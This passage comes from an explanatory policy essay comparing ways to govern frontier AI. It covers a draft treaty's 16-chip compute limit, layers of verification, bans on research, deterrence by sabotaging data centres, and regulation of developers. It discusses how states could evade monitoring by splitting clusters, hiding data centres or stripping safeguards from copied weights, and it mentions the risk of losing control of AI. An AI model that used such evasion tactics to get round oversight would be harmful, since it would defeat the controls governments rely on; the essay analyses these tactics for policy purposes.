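Scher and his co-authors chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP even on favourable assumptions about its speed, and five years at the speed assumed earlier.

The limit was also meant to be one that few individuals would reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all hobbyists. But the draft treaty counts memory as well as speed, and 54 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards exceed its memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A large gaming café or an animation studio could therefore fall under the treaty if its cards counted as AI chips, a term the draft leaves to be defined in an annex. Exempting gaming cards would spare such businesses but leave a large amount of computing power unmonitored.

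People who own no chips could keep using today's chatbots, but more capable general-purpose models might not arrive for decades. The draft acknowledges this loss, along with the damage to industry and financial markets. Whether these harms are justified depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and his co-authors think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify them, but a government that thought the chance was one in a million would reasonably refuse.

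A cheat could divide a large cluster into many small ones. A hundred groups of 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days, or somewhat longer if spreading the work lowered the model's quality. Those 1,600 chips are less than 0.01% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. This would be illegal under the draft, which counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

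Scher and his co-authors accept that no single method would find such clusters. They would combine sales records, informants and intelligence with a ban on research, because limits on chips would soon stop working without the ban. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years 16 H100s could do in 67 days what would have taken them five years at the start.

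### Informants, purchase records and inspections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and his colleagues, draws partly on 18 interviews with experts and sets out six "layers" of verification. Each layer is meant to provide separate evidence of compliance, so that a government that defeated one would still have to get past the others.

The first layer uses security features inside AI chips to record what the chips have done. The second uses network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. The third uses sensors such as power meters to estimate the site's total computing. Inspectors then rerun part of the declared work on computers they trust. If the reruns match the declared jobs but those jobs account for only 80% of the estimated computing, the owner has to explain the rest.

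The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence gathering. Governments could introduce these fairly quickly, but nobody knows how effective they would be. The three technical layers might eventually give firmer evidence, though a determined state could probably get round them until engineers have done much more research and testing.

Baker and his colleagues were concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months. Their methods do not all carry over to small clusters, and nobody can attach a network tap to a cluster that inspectors have not found. The draft treaty rates how useful different methods would be to foreign inspectors looking for clusters of various sizes:

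| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial pictures | Very useful | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
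| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

The draft's ratings are judgements rather than test results, and some are hard to explain. For clusters of 100 or fewer, it rates sales records as more useful to foreign inspectors than to domestic authorities, even though domestic authorities would have complete records and foreign inspectors might see only samples.

Purchase records can reveal small numbers of servers that satellite pictures may miss, because even a sale of two servers produces an invoice. Inspectors could compare manufacturers' and distributors' records with the declared stock and ask buyers about any difference. The records are weakest after the first sale, as chip smuggling into China has shown. Governments could also offer to buy old and broken chips, which would bring in some that the records had missed.

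The draft treaty probably overrates whistleblowers at small sites. If each person who knows about a secret project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63% when 1,000 people know, but 2% when only 20 do. *How to Catch a GPU* likewise predicts that information will become scarce as sites get smaller, because they employ fewer people. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands, yet the defection that exposed it came 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. One in a thousand may therefore be too optimistic for a closed society.

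Better protection for informants could improve those odds. The draft would make retaliation against an informant a treaty violation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented disclosure, and offer asylum to the informant's family. Nuclear safeguards include nothing comparable. Scher and his co-authors hesitate over cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to defect. Such rewards do have a domestic precedent in the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

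Interviews have a similar weakness in states that control what their citizens say. Under the draft, a researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. A government running a secret project could use this right to intimidate the researcher.

Inspections can work for a site of any size once inspectors have its address. The draft requires a government to admit them within 24 hours, much sooner than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and lets them search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the draft limits these challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and the whole council must agree to each one. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own territory by voting no, which a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot do.

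A refusal would look suspicious, and the accuser could still investigate with its own intelligence agencies. But the rule is a serious flaw in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other.

### Verifying limits on research

The research ban would cover ways of making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It would also cover better AI chips and distributed training, since both would make secret projects easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and his co-authors call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop compute requirements from falling. Ho and colleagues estimated that a single invention, the transformer network design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

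*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on such research, without specifying exactly which research the ban should cover. Eight are aimed at secret projects and twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's leading AI companies. The rest involve checking how chips are used or keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

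At a declared company, an AI system could scan code and experiment records and show inspectors only the passages that might show a violation, which would protect most trade secrets. Governments could also station auditors there permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. Staff from different departments could sign regular statements that no banned research was taking place. These statements would cost little but would do little to stop a company determined to cheat.

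A cleverer approach relies on the need to test ideas at large scale. Someone with a small hidden cluster might discover a better training method but lack the chips to train a powerful model with it, and would then be tempted to use a large, monitored data centre. If inspectors there checked every training program for unfamiliar methods, they could catch the new method even though they had missed the research that produced it. This works as long as the hidden cluster is too small to train the model.

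Researchers need little compute for the early work. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 came from work that used less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and the draft treaty would leave clusters of up to twice that size unmonitored. But many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would often need more compute to find out which ideas were worth using.

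The number of people to watch is also manageable for now. The draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. In 2025 David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget. Intelligence agencies could follow the careers of most of these people, and governments could give them other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

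A ban on frontier AI research might prevent much of it without catching anyone, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. At the threefold yearly pace of progress, the compute needed for a given ability halves in about eight months. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, halving it would take more than six years even at the 10% level. The guess could be badly wrong, especially for a government that funds a secret laboratory and protects its staff from prosecution.

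AI systems that do research would weaken a research ban. Companies are already trying to automate their engineers' work, and Scher expects AI to do much of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. A secret laboratory would then need fewer people who might reveal it, and could run as many copies of its AI researchers as its chips allowed. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring people, but inspectors can do it only on chips they know about. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban, so the ban cannot fully make up for a failure to find hidden chips.

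The ban would also need more surveillance than most scientists have accepted. One of Scher's proposals would put monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and another would use polygraph tests, which have not proved reliable for screening. He warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. American law restricts information about nuclear weapons design, but its constitutional basis is uncertain. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

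Much AI research is harder to classify than bomb design. A better way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general-purpose one, so officials would have to judge many projects before anyone knew what they would lead to. This is a good reason to try voluntary reporting and code review first, and to hold off on criminal penalties until regulators can describe the forbidden work clearly.

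### Deterrence and its targets

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the fear of sabotage to restrain the great powers. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of its own system, rivals could disrupt the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre. The researchers think such sabotage would be relatively easy and that the threat of it already exists. Unlike the draft treaty, this approach would not require rivals to agree on inspections or trust each other's declarations.

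A state also needs less information to threaten a rival's leading project than to verify a treaty. It has to know that the project exists, roughly how advanced it is, and how to disrupt it. A spy on the staff or access to the company's network might be enough. If only a very large cluster could produce superintelligence, the state does not have to find every small one. Missing chips therefore matter less for deterrence than for a treaty with a 16-chip threshold.

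Attacks would fail against a project that rivals could not find or reach. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list surveillance of rival projects among the hard problems with no purely technical solution. Distributed training would make attacks harder, because they would have to hit many sites. Google's recent method for training through equipment failures might also help a project keep going after losing several sites.

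Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to be open about their data centres, build them far from cities, and make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project. Openness would reduce false alarms, and distance from cities would reduce civilian deaths. But an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets, so a government that expected an attack would have a strong reason to leave its most important site off the list. In this way, deterrence discourages the full declarations that a chip registry depends on.

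An attack might also come too late. Destroying a data centre does not destroy a finished model if someone has already copied its weights elsewhere. An effective attack would have to come during training, when the model's eventual abilities are least certain. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is doing a dangerous training run or ordinary work, so the decision to attack would depend on spies or intercepted messages. Such intelligence can be badly wrong, as American and British intelligence on Iraq was in 2003, even after years of attention to a single country.

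Nuclear history gives governments only limited reason to expect that using force would work. Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its reactor, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes of 2025. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

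Supporters can reply that AI projects are more fragile than nuclear ones, because a large cluster needs constant power, cooling and repairs, whereas uranium can sit in a container for years. They can also argue that the aim is to discourage dangerous projects, so a successful threat would never lead to an attack. This is plausible for a few giant data centres that both sides can see, but much less convincing if a rival could succeed with ten thousand chips in an unknown building.

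The draft treaty would regulate the same threat. Its Article XII would let members use sabotage, seizure of chips or military force to stop the development of superintelligence when other measures have failed. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. A country under attack might well ignore that promise, but clear conditions for stopping could still help prevent a wider war.

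Hendrycks and colleagues intend deterrence only for states with a lot to lose, so it does not replace the chip tracking they propose against terrorists.

### Regulating developers and preparing defences

Governments could also stop trying to prevent others from getting powerful AI, and instead regulate the companies that build and sell it, punish harmful uses, and strengthen likely targets of attack. The AI Frontiers article that called nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework argues for practical rules for each sector, and the essay from Hyperdimensional questions whether any fixed compute threshold can keep working. Both objections are compatible with believing that AI can cause harm.

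Falling compute requirements considerably strengthen the case for regulating how AI is used rather than who can access it, because restrictions on access have to cover more people every year. Rules about uses can stay the same when the hardware changes. A law against fraud, for example, applies whether the AI model involved ran on one chip or a thousand. A government can also enforce such rules without permission to inspect a rival's data centres.

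Some harmful projects also depend on physical steps that are easier to control than chips. Someone who used AI to design a pathogen would still have to make it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and refuse those that match known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this screening as an example for AI companies, which could detect and refuse dangerous requests. They also want companies to protect their model weights from theft. Both measures help only while the model stays with a company that applies them, because anyone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards.

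This approach still relies partly on compute, mainly to identify the developers worth regulating. The California advisers' idea of using a compute threshold as a first filter fits it well. Many methods for checking declared organisations, such as resident auditors and compulsory record-keeping, also fit well because the inspectors already know where to go.

Baker and his colleagues give an example of a rule governments might adopt. A developer would have to test whether a model made weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and could not release it widely before dealing with any serious risk. To enforce this, inspectors would have to establish that the company released the same model it had tested. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that even perfect compliance would not prove that the tests measured the right danger.

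Self-reporting would not be enough. Baker and his colleagues cite reports of AI companies that rushed products to market and fell short of commitments to invest in safety. Under strong competition, even a well-meaning company may cut corners if it expects its rivals to do so. Independent auditors could reduce this problem within one country, but they would do little about a foreign government's own project, because that government's inspectors and developers would answer to the same leaders.

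Scher and his co-authors do not think defences could be enough. They say some AI-assisted attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to stop. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may act before they do. For example, AI could learn to break into the computer systems of hospitals and power stations before anyone had repaired the software. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

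Their argument is stronger the more dangerous technologies there are to defend against. If AI made 20 new ones possible, and each had an independent 10% chance of defeating every defence, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. If each had a 1% chance, that would fall to 18%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the evidence doesn't support calling such a failure "overwhelmingly likely". But a policy that relied entirely on defences would need them to work against every one of these threats.

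Advocates of adaptation can answer that a ban has a similar weakness, since one undetected project could defeat it. They can also argue that defenders would have the most capable models first, although that head start would help much more against hacking than against a pandemic.

The choice therefore depends more on the specific danger than on a general view of AI. Governments could leave most uses to ordinary law and defence, and reserve the most intrusive controls for the few abilities that look hardest to defend against. They would need tests to identify those abilities before a model spread, and no test can yet do this reliably.

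### What governments could agree first

Scher and his co-authors admit that their treaty has no realistic chance at present. In mid-2025, they judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They think that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause in other countries, it would probably gain a couple of years.

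An appendix to the draft treaty therefore describes how the two governments might begin with smaller steps. They would jointly declare that they would not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other essential services. Their officials would then set up secure lines of communication and exchange confidential reports each year. The reports would cover the purpose and abilities of their most important AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres, but would not include the model weights. Each government would also tell the other before starting a very large training run.

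None of these early steps requires a complete inventory of chips. A false report would still be useful evidence if satellite images or informants contradicted it, as the IAEA found when it compared governments' declarations with other records. But such exchanges would mainly cover large data centres, which both governments can probably find already. They would reassure governments much less about the small clusters that the full treaty has to control.

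In the next stage, before accepting binding limits, the two governments would test ways to check what each other's chips were doing. They could try network taps and power sensors at a few volunteer sites, where a failure would not endanger a treaty. Baker and his colleagues want such trials to include teams that try to defeat the equipment. They point out that a crisis can make rivals cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, and want the methods to be ready before one happens.

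Governments might reach an agreement before the verification equipment is ready. According to the draft treaty, verification features built into chips would need another two to five years of development before governments could trust them against a capable state. Adding them to existing chips might take one or two years more, and only if someone already knew where those chips were.
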